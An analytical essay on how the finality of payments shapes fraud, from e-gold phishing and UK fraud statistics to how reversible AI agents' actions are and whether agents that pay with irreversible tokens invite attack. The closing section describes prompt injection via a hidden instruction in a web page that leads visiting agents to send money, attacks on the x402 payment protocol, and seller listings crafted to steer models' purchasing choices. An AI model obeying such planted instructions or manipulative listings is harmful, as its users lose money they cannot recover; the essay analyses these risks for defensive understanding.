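The price in this example is a hundredth of the card's potential value. The banks' defences account for a factor of ten, the cheats for a factor of five, and the buyer's profit for a factor of two. Other assumptions would give a different split, and we can't tell from the price alone which is right. A low price means that p × (1 − r) × (1 − c) is small, whether because the password may be fake, the bank may reverse the payment, or the person cashing out may demand a large share.

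Florêncio and Herley also observed that they knew of no published study that had recorded a sale on these markets, only offers. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) has since estimated sales on a site offering stolen user profiles, which contain what a buyer needs to impersonate somebody online. Over 161 days in 2021, the site listed about 98,000 profiles and sold roughly 20,000 of them within a day, at an average of $27.

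Newer markets seem better organised than the old chat channels, but their prices are still low. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) reports a median asking price of $5 for access to a victim's device on one marketplace, and $7 for a single account on another. One seller offered an account with a listed balance of $13,606 for $50. This is weak evidence that cheats were not the only reason for low prices. The second marketplace also sold access to services like Spotify, so many of the accounts may have contained no money.

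It is less clear whether mules are still scarce. *Cyber Slavery Infrastructures* (2025) reports that India identified 376,386 mule accounts between May 2023 and July 2024. Mules may be plentiful, or criminals may need that many accounts because banks keep shutting them down. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) draws on research into several kinds of online crime and finds that the means of attack are cheap and easy to expand, while ways of cashing out are still scarce. For example, sellers who advertised through spam could replace their websites much more easily than they could replace the few banks that processed their card payments.

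### Accounts that need no mule

If an account can make irreversible payments directly, as e-gold accounts could, a thief doesn't need a mule. Someone who stole e-gold might still have wanted an exchanger to turn it into dollars, but he didn't have to trick a stranger into risking their own bank account.

In the example at the start, saving a 10% commission raises the thief's profit from $13 to $15 when nothing is recovered. Not needing a mule can matter far more when mules are scarce. If he can find one for only a tenth of the accounts he breaks into, his average takings fall to $1.80 after commission, and he loses an average of $3.20 per attempt. He would still make $15 by attacking irreversible accounts. If finality attracted thieves to e-gold, it probably did so largely by removing the need for mules.

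The prices of stolen profiles fit this explanation. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020) found that profiles with access to cryptocurrency sites cost about $10 more than those without, a markup of 150% over the average profile. Access to money-transfer services added about $6, or 90%. Thieves may value such accounts because the money is easy to move, but cryptocurrency owners might also have more to steal.

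The formula omits reimbursement because refunding the victim takes nothing from the thief. Reimbursement can still affect him indirectly. If Florêncio and Herley are right, Regulation E, which limits customers' losses from unauthorized transfers, did a good deal to keep American bank transfers reversible.

Defenders can also reduce the chance of success instead of raising the recovery rate. At a 2% success rate, the thief in the example (without a mule) breaks even when the recovery rate is 75%. At 1%, he breaks even when it is 50%, and at 0.5%, only when nothing is recovered. So a system with final payments can still be a poor target if attacks rarely succeed. If AccSent had reduced the success rate from 2% to 0.2%, the thief would have lost an average of $3 per attempt, even with no recovery.

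Lower success rates and higher recovery rates are only partial substitutes, because a thief can respond to a lower success rate by choosing richer victims. If each attempt costs him $5 and has a 0.5% chance of success, he makes an average profit of $5 per attempt on accounts holding $2,000 when nothing is recovered. With a 95% recovery rate, he would lose an average of $4.50 per attempt, and would need accounts holding more than $20,000 to make a profit.

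Better passwords may also prevent few thefts where mules are the bottleneck. If criminals already have far more bank passwords than they can use, halving the number they steal might not prevent any thefts. E-gold thieves had no such surplus, because they could use each password as soon as they stole it.

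## Whether fraud follows irreversible payment

If thieves care about the chance of losing what they steal, there should be more fraud where payments are hard to reverse. Thieves might pick victims who keep their money in a system like e-gold, or they might rob ordinary bank accounts and use e-gold only to get the money out. The evidence that thieves use irreversible systems to get money out is stronger than the evidence that they single out those systems' customers.

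### Anderson's study for the Federal Reserve

Much of this evidence comes from a study of fraud involving non-bank payment companies, which Ross Anderson presented to the Federal Reserve in 2007. Anderson reported that phishers sent stolen money through two or three hacked accounts and then turned it into e-gold.

Anderson concluded that e-gold attracted phishers because nobody could revoke its payments. People had thought the attraction was that the company ignored warrants, which made the money hard to trace, but by 2007 e-gold did respond to warrants and stolen money was still going there. In *Follow the money, stupid*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, he wrote that e-gold and Western Union helped phishers by making stolen funds harder to recover.

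Tracing and revoking are difficult to separate in practice, because a bank usually has to trace a payment before it can recover it. The detour through hacked accounts suggests that thieves worried about both. If they had cared only about revocation, they could have bought e-gold straight from the first victim's account. But each extra transfer also gave the banks another payment to unwind. E-gold's new cooperation may not have deterred thieves much, because a warrant takes time and the account it leads to might be in a false name.

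Anderson reported that the typical bank recovered between 60% and 95% of phished funds, and that the one bank recovering only 60% suffered most of the losses. Thieves seem to have found the bank with the weakest recovery and concentrated on it.

But this may only reflect how losses are counted. If "losses" means the money still missing after recovery, a bank that recovers 60% of stolen money loses 40 cents per stolen dollar, while a bank that recovers 95% loses 5 cents. The first bank would lose eight times as much even if thieves stole the same amount from both.

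Suppose phishers steal $1 million from each of eight banks. Seven recover 95% of the money and lose $350,000 between them. The eighth recovers 60% and loses $400,000, or 53% of all losses, even though the thieves had no preference among the banks. If the other seven recovered only 85%, they would lose $1.05 million between them, and the eighth bank's share would fall to 28%. Phishers would then have to steal more than $2.6 million from the eighth bank before it bore more than half of the losses.

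Anderson's slides don't specify whether the losses include money that was later recovered. If they do, thieves did take more from that bank, though perhaps only because it was large. The attacks may also have caused the poor recovery, since a bank may not have enough staff to chase thousands of stolen payments. The figure fits Anderson's explanation but is weak evidence for it.

Two of his Cambridge colleagues, Clayton and Moore (2007), similarly thought in *Tackling “phishing”* that back-office controls on transfers were the main difference between banks with high losses and banks with low ones. Such controls can stop a suspicious payment before it leaves as well as retrieve it afterwards, so the observation doesn't isolate the effect of reversibility.

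A survey by the research company Gartner was also consistent with Anderson's view. SC Magazine reported that 1.6 million phishing victims had recovered 65% of their losses, up from 54% in 2006. Gartner attributed part of the increase to a decline in payment methods that don't allow refunds. But a victim answering a survey would probably count a refund from the bank as a recovery, even if the thief kept all the money.

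In *Review and Commentary on “Closing the Phishing Hole”*, Oliver (2007), the Federal Reserve's reviewer, was less convinced that revocability should come first. He wrote as an operator of the automated clearing house, the network that American banks use for direct debits and similar payments. Customers had 60 days to return a debit they had not authorised, and the bank that had submitted it was liable. Yet Oliver described a "Wild West" of dubious lenders, gambling businesses and investment schemes collecting money through the network. He wanted better identification, closer monitoring and fines, and he thought banks also needed some payments to be final so they could manage their risk.

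The right to reverse a payment therefore did not keep dishonest businesses away, perhaps because too few customers used it in time. Even a generous rule leaves the recovery rate close to zero if hardly anyone uses it.

### Grigg's objections

Ian Grigg disliked Anderson's paper and said he stopped counting its errors. He listed some of them in the comments under Financial Cryptography's *Leadership, the very definition of fraud, and the court of security ideas* (2007).

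His most important objection was that stolen money often didn't pass through e-gold or Western Union. In many thefts, he wrote, it moved only through banks, ending at "banks in strange faraway places". If so, closing e-gold would have done little to stop phishing.

This is a good objection to blaming nonbanks, but a weaker one against the idea that thieves seek out money they can keep. A transfer to a distant bank may be reversible under some rule, but the money can still be lost if the victim's bank can't get the other bank to cooperate in time. Anderson's slides list Finnish banks alongside e-gold and Western Union as places where thieves could get irrevocable payments cheaply, so he wasn't blaming only nonbanks.

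A reader called Toby asked Grigg how often phished money ended up at a nonbank. Grigg asked around but did not expect a useful answer, because he suspected that nobody had seriously tried to measure it. Another reader suggested that far more money was phished from banks than from e-gold, comparing the two amounts to a blue whale and a snake.

Grigg also disputed Anderson's claim that phishing started in 2003, saying it had started against online financial institutions in 2001, with e-gold as the target. This correction supports Anderson's argument, since it means that phishers attacked a system with final payments before they turned to the banks in earnest. The support is weaker because the emails Seth Gordon received in March 2001 also imitated PayPal.

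The two men also disagreed about the size of the losses. Anderson put American phishing losses in 2006 at over $100 million. Grigg thought they had passed $1 billion a year by the middle of 2004, and Gartner estimated them at $3.2 billion at about the time the two were arguing. When estimates of the total differ by a factor of thirty, nobody can say with much confidence where most of the money went.

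### PayPal and the asset managers

Anderson acknowledged that PayPal was a big phishing target, even though it could revoke a payment for 180 days and, he noted, prevented people from withdrawing cash in countries it considered risky. PayPal is therefore the hardest case to explain if phishers chose their victims by whether their payments were final.

Florêncio and Herley compared PayPal with the four largest American financial firms by assets under management: State Street, Fidelity, Capital Group and Vanguard. Together, the four firms managed about $4.75 trillion. In 2007 they received less than 1% of phishing attacks combined, while 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal.

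Better login security at the asset managers does not explain the difference. Fidelity's customers logged in with a username and password, and as late as June 2010 Fidelity did not offer the security token that PayPal customers could request. Florêncio and Herley attribute the difference to the fact that PayPal existed to help strangers pay each other, whereas people used Fidelity mainly to hold their savings. Fidelity's customers could write cheques and send wires but probably did so rarely. A thief with a Fidelity password would have had access to a lot of money but would have had few ways to move it.

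The comparison also shows that large balances alone don't attract phishers. But it counts fake websites rather than thefts, and phishers had a simpler reason to imitate PayPal. They emailed huge lists of strangers, and a message about an account is wasted on anyone without one. A company with many ordinary customers would therefore be a good one to imitate, whatever its refund rules.

Clayton and Moore give more detailed figures, but they leave out the sites of "rock-phish", a gang that attacked several banks at once and that Anderson thought was responsible for over half of all phishing. Of the remaining sites, 23.8% targeted PayPal, well below the 40% that Florêncio and Herley quote. EBay came next with 15.3%, followed by Bank of America with 12.1%. E-gold had 0.9%, or about 15 sites, and Western Union had 0.7%.

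So phishers rarely imitated the two companies that Anderson named as their favourite ways to get stolen money out. We would expect this if thieves stole mainly from bank customers and used e-gold to keep the proceeds. But e-gold was tiny, so 15 sites may have been a lot for its size. Irreversible payment also doesn't easily explain why eBay ranked second, since it was a marketplace and phishers presumably wanted its users' accounts to run fake auctions.

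PayPal's payments may also have been less revocable in practice than its rules implied. One reader of Anderson's blog post complained that some defrauded PayPal users had never got their money back. And reversing a payment doesn't recover goods the seller has already posted. If a thief uses a stolen PayPal account to buy a camera, PayPal can take the money back from the seller, but the thief still has the camera.

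Phishers seem to have been drawn to these services more by the ease of paying strangers than by the finality of payments. PayPal and e-gold both made such payments easy, and phishers attacked both from early on, although only e-gold's payments were irrevocable. Finality could still have made each successful theft from e-gold more valuable, but we can't tell from counts of phishing sites whether it did.

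### Cards and bank transfers in Britain

Britain publishes unusually detailed figures on payment fraud, which allow a comparison between payments that are easy and hard to reverse. Card payments are at the soft end of the May scale. Most bank transfers now go through Faster Payments, which moves money almost immediately, and customers have no general right to reverse them.

Criminals steal through bank transfers in two ways. They may get into an account and send the money themselves, which the industry calls unauthorised remote banking fraud. Or they may trick the account holder into sending it, which is authorised push payment (APP) fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, gives these totals for 2025, before any recovery:

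| Type of fraud | Losses | Change since 2024 | Cases | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £594.9m | 0% | 3,775,687 | £158 |
| Unauthorised remote banking | £104.4m | −27% | 37,646 | £2,773 |
| Authorised push payment | £576.4m | +19% | 248,070 | £2,324 |
| Cheques | £4.1m | −49% | 795 | £5,157 |

Criminals stole more through cards than through either kind of transfer fraud, and there were about 13 times as many card cases as transfer cases. But the average successful transfer fraud brought in roughly 15 times as much. This could be because transfers are final, but people also make larger payments by transfer, and a stolen card has a spending limit.

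Fraud is better measured as the amount stolen as a share of the amount moved than as a total, because a system that people use more will usually have more fraud. Open Banking (2026), which monitors British payments that customers start through third-party apps, reports the banks' impression that fraud on these payments is growing broadly in line with their use.

UK Finance gives this ratio for cards as 0.057, which must be a percentage, so criminals took about 5.7p of every £100 spent. The ratio was 0.084 in 2016, so card fraud has fallen per pound spent even though the number of cases has more than doubled.

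The report has no such ratio for transfers, but the two kinds of transfer fraud came to £681 million, which would match the card rate if people and businesses transferred about £1.2 trillion in the year. The true total is almost certainly far higher, because transfers include house purchases and payments between companies. There is probably less fraud per pound transferred, therefore, than per pound spent on cards.

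The comparison doesn't support the idea that irreversible payments always have the higher fraud rate. It also doesn't show that thieves prefer reversible payments, because a company paying its regular supplier £10 million adds a lot to the total value of transfers but gives most thieves no opportunity to steal.

Card fraud survives partly because reversing the payment often takes nothing from the thief. UK Finance describes a scheme in which a criminal advertises a discounted product on social media. When a shopper orders it, the criminal buys the product from a genuine shop with somebody else's card, has it sent to the shopper, and keeps the shopper's money. The cardholder's bank can reverse the card payment, but by then the shop has sent the goods. The shopper has received what he ordered, so he has no reason to try to get his money back from the criminal.

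### Changes in security and speed

Changes to payments in Britain help separate the effect of finality from other influences on fraud. When British banks began asking for a PIN instead of a signature, fraud in shops fell. But fraud at foreign cash machines and remote fraud using card details both soared, according to Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*. Criminals could copy a British card and use the copy abroad more easily than the banks had expected. PINs had made some frauds harder and left others as easy as before, so criminals moved to the easier ones. Remote purchases still made up 71% of card fraud losses in 2025.

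Faster Payments sped up bank transfers, which had taken three days under the older system, BACS. In *Risk and Privacy Implications of Consumer Payment Innovation in the Connected Age* (2012), Anderson saw the switch as a test of his earlier finding. Industry insiders told him that losses were rising, but he knew of no published data. He hoped to learn more by comparing banks, whose limits on a single payment ranged from £5,000 to £100,000.

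Later figures fit his expectation for a while. Moore and Anderson put online banking fraud losses at £59.7 million in 2009. By 2020, losses had risen to £159.7 million. Many more people were banking online by then, so faster payment was not the only possible cause.

Then the losses fell to £52.6 million in 2025, although transfers were no slower or easier to revoke. Some of the fraud moved to phones as customers did, but combined internet and mobile banking losses still fell by almost half, from £181 million in 2020 to £97 million. UK Finance credits security improvements with some of the fall, and says banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through remote banking in 2025. As with e-gold's AccSent, theft became less common while payments stayed just as final.

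Slow payments give a bank more time to detect fraud. Banks stopped 96% of attempted cheque fraud by value in 2025, but only about 69% in 2023, when cheques cleared no faster. A delay therefore helps only if the bank uses the time well.

### After Britain made banks refund scam victims

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people who fall for APP scams over Faster Payments. Seers reported for Reuters that no other country requires this. The PSR (2026), the regulator that introduced the rule, says victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the eligible money they lost in the rule's first 18 months.

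The rule requires banks to reimburse victims but leaves payments as final as before. Its results can show whether banks prevent more fraud when they have to pay for it, but not what would happen if payments became reversible.

*Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, Frontier Economics' evaluation for the regulator, found that the policy reduced APP losses over Faster Payments by about 21%, or £73 million a year. A summary from the PSR adds that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams and that the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most.

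UK Finance's figures appear to show the opposite, with APP losses over Faster Payments rising 20%, from £384.2 million in 2024 to £460.9 million in 2025.

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sources date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam in the year it is confirmed, which for a fake investment may be years after the payment. The evaluation counted scams by payment date. UK Finance (2026) objected that this gives an incomplete picture, because victims of recent investment and romance scams may not yet know they were scammed. UK Finance's total for 2025 therefore includes some scams from before the rule, while a count by payment date will miss some from after it.

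Late discovery probably isn't the whole explanation. Without investment and romance scams, UK Finance's total for APP fraud still rises by 7%, from £294 million to £316 million. Losses to purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for something that never arrives, grew by 20%, and most of those victims would notice within weeks.

The rule's effect is also hard to judge because losses were already changing before it took effect. APP losses rose from £421 million in 2020 to £583 million in 2021, then fell to £485 million in 2022. Plenitude Consulting reports that losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) acknowledges that firms had been strengthening their controls since 2023 and that the rule was not their only reason. The rule probably reduced some kinds of fraud, but £73 million a year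 is less than either the rise in 2021 or the fall in 2022.

The mix of scams has changed more clearly than the total. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or builder and a criminal diverts the money. These and impersonation scams fell from over half of all APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the victim pays the person he meant to pay, but that person is a criminal. Losses to these scams rose by 35% in 2025. UK Finance points out that banks can catch a diverted payment by checking whether the name matches the account, but this doesn't help when the victim trusts the payee. Both kinds of scam mostly use the same fast transfers, so the difference in trend must come from how easily banks and their customers can spot them.

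International transfers may show the effect of recovery more clearly, since money sent abroad is harder to get back. APP losses through them rose by 40% in 2025, to £69.6 million, and the number of payments doubled. But the refund rule doesn't cover these transfers, which gives banks less reason to stop them, so finality is again only one possible explanation.

### Equally final payments with unequal fraud

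Like e-gold, cryptocurrency often combines irrevocable payments with speed, easy access and anonymity, and some owners hold large balances. We can't infer from a high rate of theft in such a system which feature attracted the thieves. Instant bank transfers, such as Britain's or those on Brazil's Pix, raise a similar problem, because faster payment also leaves less time to recover the money.

Comparing firms that use the same payment system is more informative, since they all follow the same rules on finality. Plenitude Consulting's summary of the British regulator's data for 2024 compares fraud rates among the firms that received the stolen money. Smaller firms had rates 41 times higher, by value, than the 14 largest banking groups.

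A criminal may find it easier to open an account at a small firm than at a big bank, or to recruit somebody who already has one there. A payment to the small firm is no more final, but the firm may be slower to notice and freeze the money, which would let him keep more of it. Anderson's bank with 60% recovery may have attracted thieves for the same reason, if it attracted them at all.

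## Which actions of AI agents cannot be undone

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for customers paying $100 a month. In December, it extended them to customers paying $20 (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta and the startup Instinct offer similar agents.

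Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can work around the clock. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

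Other ChatGPT features work inside companies' own systems. OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can write to tools such as Google Drive, Outlook and Dropbox. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help pages, also lists actions on code and on the systems that test and release it. According to OpenAI, some users can set up tasks that start whenever a Gmail or Slack message arrives. The user may therefore not be watching when the agent acts.

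OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set for their Dots and a separate check before a Dot acts. These controls are more useful if someone knows in advance which mistakes can't be undone.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions by what it would take to put things right afterwards.

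| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, that leaves things acceptable | Creating a database table, which may leave a small trace when the agent deletes it |
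| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work | Closing a browser tab that contains an unsaved draft |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Sending a private document to an outsider |

Under this proposal, an agent could take R0 and R1 actions on its own but would need explicit approval for R4 actions. The classes don't measure how much harm an action does. A birthday greeting sent a day early is irreversible but trivial, while a compensable mistake can be very expensive.

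An agent can restore the exact state that existed before it acted only if there is a full record of that state, the agent can already write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

For example, an agent might change a price on a company's website from £100 to £10 by mistake. The site keeps old versions and the agent has permission to republish them, so it restores the page five minutes later. But if a customer ordered at £10 in the meantime, restoring the page doesn't cancel the order.

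A log of an agent's actions may supply the record needed for recovery, but the agent may still lack permission to restore anything, and a log can't undo what outsiders have done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers and other public documents about agents, and found clear accounts of monitoring records in 37 of them but of recovery in only two. Developers may have recovery features that these documents leave out.

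### Disclosure

Waghmare and Sufi put every deliberate disclosure to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A backup doesn't help after a disclosure, because the owner still has the information and the problem is that somebody else has it too.

An agent can disclose information through an action that appears only to read. To fetch a web page, it sends the site an address, which can include other text. If that text contains a customer's name, the site's owner can learn the name, although the agent has changed nothing. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi tested a check that treats outgoing requests as R4 once an agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

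### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Most of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, 57% are in R4, the highest class, and only 15% allow an exact restoration.

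These are counts of tools, and agents use some tools more often than others. An agent might read a hundred files for each email it sends.

The labels are also only drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and six were lower.

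Agreement was lowest for the tools labeled R1, or exactly restorable. Sufi reviewed all 31 and kept only one in R1, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Agreement was higher at the two ends of the scale, where the labels matched for 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools.

The match rate of 51% probably understates agreement across the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. If the reviewed tools are typical of their classes, the overall rate would be about 74%. By the same method, the number of R4 tools would rise from 115 to roughly 165, but more than half of that increase depends on three R0 tools that Sufi moved to R4. A single reviewer who helped write the paper and saw an AI's suggestions can't settle which labels are right.

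Some of the disagreement was about which effects to count. If an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar, the calendar may email everyone invited. Under the scheme's rules, the class depends only on whether the agent can move the meeting back. A reviewer who also considers the people who have already read the email will choose a higher class.

The makers of MCP tools can label them, for example as read-only or destructive, but these labels don't show whether anyone can undo the action. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels to their own five classes, the result differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Ten tools labeled read-only were in R4 in the registry.

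### What better planning can't fix

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, arrived at a similar scheme by asking what happens when a user changes his mind while an agent is working. They divide actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that has created a file can delete it.
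- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

This scheme has no equivalent of R3, so it has no obvious place for a deletion that only an administrator can reverse. The two schemes also treat email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi would put it in R4 if it delivered information to an outsider. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it revealed a colleague's medical history.

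Zhai and colleagues then state a proposition about what happens when an action the agent has already taken conflicts with the user's new instructions. If the action was idempotent, the agent has nothing to undo. If it was reversible, the agent must perform the inverse action, which usually takes little effort. If it was compensable, the agent must compensate for its effects. If it was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. A better planner or a more capable model wouldn't change these consequences, because the agent has already acted.

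The proof is a few lines long because, as they write, each case "follows directly from the definitions". If an irreversible action is one that nothing can compensate for, no planner can compensate for it. The proposition is a useful reminder that intelligence can't make up for a missing means of recovery. But it doesn't help us decide which real actions are irreversible, which is the harder question.

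Some of it doesn't quite follow from the definitions either. The definition of a compensable action doesn't mention cost, so the claim that compensation always costs something is an extra assumption. Irreversible actions also include those that are merely too expensive to compensate for, so somebody willing to pay enough could sometimes still satisfy the new instructions.

Better planning before acting can also prevent these losses. An agent organising a dinner could confirm the date with the guests before it pays a deposit. Zhai and colleagues suggest postponing irreversible steps.

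They go further in a corollary, which predicts the share of costly actions from the tools available. If three-quarters of an agent's tools are idempotent or reversible, they expect at least a quarter of its actions to have unavoidable costs. This would hold if the agent used all its tools equally often, but an agent may use some tools more than others. An agent with three tools for reading and one for sending email might take 12 actions and send only one email, while the corollary predicts at least three costly actions.

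In the main experiment, an agent worked through simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps and received a new instruction that contradicted something it had already done. One method undid everything and started again, which wasted an average of 11.4 completed steps. Another went back only as far as the first conflicting action and wasted 0.8. A language model graded the results of the two methods similarly, at 3.17 and 3.07 out of 5, and gave 3.79 to an agent that knew the final instructions from the start.

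Good software can therefore make it much easier to change one's mind, even if it can't remove every difficulty. But Zhai and colleagues assigned each simulated tool to a class themselves, so the experiment couldn't test whether real tools fit the classes.

### A deleted post

Suppose an agent publishes a company's unannounced results and deletes the post a minute later. Deleting the post restores the company's page, but anyone who read or copied it still has the figures. If nobody saw the post, deleting it solved the problem completely, but the company may have no way of knowing whether anyone did.

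Some readers may also have acted on what they read. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) points out that an agent's action can cause people elsewhere to do something irreversible. An investor who sold his shares after reading the figures won't get them back when the company deletes the post.

### A refunded purchase

An agent buys a £200 plane ticket for the wrong day and cancels it for a £30 fee. If the price of a ticket for the right day has since risen from £200 to £350, the mistake has cost the user £180, which is the fee plus the £150 price rise. Judged by the fee alone, this looks like a clear case of R2, because the fee is known and limited.

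The class can also depend on the seller. If a shop refunds purchases automatically for 30 days, a mistaken purchase is compensable during that time. If staff must approve the refund, the purchase is closer to R3. After the 30 days, the buyer may have no remedy except reselling the goods.

Whether a direct payment can be undone depends more on the recipient than on the tool the agent uses. Zhai and colleagues give a settled financial transaction as an example of an irreversible action, but an agent that accidentally pays a regular supplier twice will probably get the second payment back. It probably won't recover the same amount sent to a thief through the same bank.

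### A leaked password

Changing a leaked password can make the leak harmless without undoing it. An e-gold customer who changed his passphrase before a phisher tried it would have kept his gold. If the phisher had already moved the gold, changing the passphrase would only have protected later deposits.

Someone whose password leaks can change it and make the leaked copy useless, but someone whose medical record leaks has no similar remedy. Waghmare and Sufi's rule puts both disclosures in R4, which is a sensible default for an agent deciding whether to send something. But after a leak, the owner needs to know whether there is still time to prevent the harm.

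### A restored file

An agent can erase other people's work when it undoes its own mistake. For example, an agent might wrongly rewrite a paragraph of a shared document, and a colleague might then add a new section. If the agent restores the copy it saved before its edit, it also deletes the colleague's section. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with both files and a database.

The users wanted the document as it would have been without the agent's mistake. By eleven, that would have included the new section, so returning to the earlier state was the wrong aim. The longer an agent waits to restore an old copy, the more of other people's work it is likely to erase.

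### Who is acting, when, and who has seen the result

The same deletion can belong to several classes. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's record, and only an administrator can restore it, using a backup the company keeps for 30 days. The deletion is R3 for that agent, but it could be R1 for an agent with the administrator's permissions if no outsider had seen or acted on the change. Once the backup expires, the deletion is R4 for everybody. Giving agents access to backups would make more of their mistakes reversible, but it might also let them delete the backups.

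In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, even the result of closing a browser tab depended on the browser and how the page stored its text. A fixed reversibility label for each tool can therefore only be a starting point.

The classes describe what the agent can recover, but the person harmed may be somebody else. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The agent might easily restore the booking if it were alerted to the mistake, but the passenger may not have been told and may have no way to ask for a correction. If he finds out at the airport, it may be too late to get him onto the flight.

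Whether an action can be undone can depend more on whether an outsider has seen the result than on how much time has passed. An agent might give a stranger access to a folder of private documents for a week. If reliable records show that nobody opened the folder, withdrawing access leaves the owner no worse off. But withdrawing access after two minutes is too late if the stranger has already copied the documents.

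## Whether irreversibility makes AI agents more attractive to attack

A stranger who copies a company's private documents has done something the company can't undo, but he may have no way of making money from it. To show that irreversible actions make AI agents tempting targets, one therefore has to show more than that agents take them. The argument has five premises:

1. A thief makes more money when victims recover less of what he takes.
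2. AI agents take actions that nobody can reverse.
3. Outsiders can influence which of those actions an agent takes.
4. The attacker gains something from the action.
5. The action becomes final before anyone notices it.

All five have to be true of the same action, as they can be of a payment to a thief. When an attacker gets an agent to delete a file, the owner may lose it permanently while the attacker gains nothing.

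### When attacks cost almost nothing

LoJack seems to have deterred car thieves partly by making recovery more likely, which supports the premise about profit. But the chance of recovery has less influence on attacks that cost almost nothing. Someone who steals from bank accounts has to keep finding new money mules, while someone who hides an instruction in a web page spends about the same whether ten agents read it or a million.

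Suppose such a page costs $100 to set up, a million agents visit it, and one in 100 follows the instruction and sends $3. The attacker takes $30,000 if all the payments are final, and keeps $1,500 if somebody recovers 95% of the money. The attack is profitable in both cases, but about 20 times as profitable when payments are final.

Agents can take irreversible actions, as Waghmare and Sufi's registry of tools illustrates. But when an agent shops with its user's credit card, the bank can reverse the payments. Agents that pay in digital currency are more like e-gold's customers, whose payments were irreversible.

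### How x402 works

x402 is a protocol that lets a program pay for something on the web while requesting it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released it in May 2025. Its name comes from 402, a code that the web's designers reserved for "payment required" and that websites had hardly used.

Suppose an agent wants weather data that costs one cent. It requests the data, and the server replies with the 402 code, the price and an address to pay. The agent signs an authorisation for one cent in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth a dollar, and resends its request with the authorisation attached. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks it and submits the payment to a blockchain. The server then sends the data. All this takes a few seconds, and nobody has to approve it.

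Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* that programs had made about 130 million x402 transactions by May 2026, although monthly volume had fallen since its peak in late 2025. As with e-gold, a buyer can't cancel a payment once it has settled.

### Attacks on x402

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, found that in most of their attacks the seller loses money, rather than the buyer. The seller may never be paid if its server delivers before a payment is final. If the server doesn't record which payments it has accepted, it may deliver repeatedly for the same one. On a test network, one website delivered 248 times for one payment. People who haven't paid can also get paid content if a shared cache has stored it.

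In these cases, delivery is the irreversible action, because the seller can't take back data it has sent. Ling and colleagues also treat a dishonest buyer as the main attacker. Such a buyer is trying to avoid paying, so the finality of x402 payments doesn't help them.

In another attack, the buyer pays but receives nothing. Someone who intercepts a payment authorisation can use it before the server does, and the server then refuses to deliver. The signed authorisation specifies who receives the money, so an outsider can't redirect it to himself. The buyer's loss is final, but the attacker gains nothing unless he is also the seller.

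A dishonest seller can profit more directly by getting agents to choose him. Agents find x402 sellers through directories, where each seller writes his own description. Li and colleagues added a seller whose listing they had written to appeal to language models. That seller won 71.8% of MiniMax-M2.7's choices, 69.4% of GPT-5.3's and 68.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

These figures are shares of the agents' choices, not increases caused by the manipulation. In a separate test, a single planted seller with a more ordinary listing won 26% to 29% of each model's choices, so the manipulated description seems to have added a little over 40 percentage points.

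An honest shop might use the same tricks to win customers, and winning them this way isn't theft. But a seller who delivers worthless data has less to fear if the buyer can't dispute the payment. He would still need many customers to make much money, since each request brings in only about a cent.

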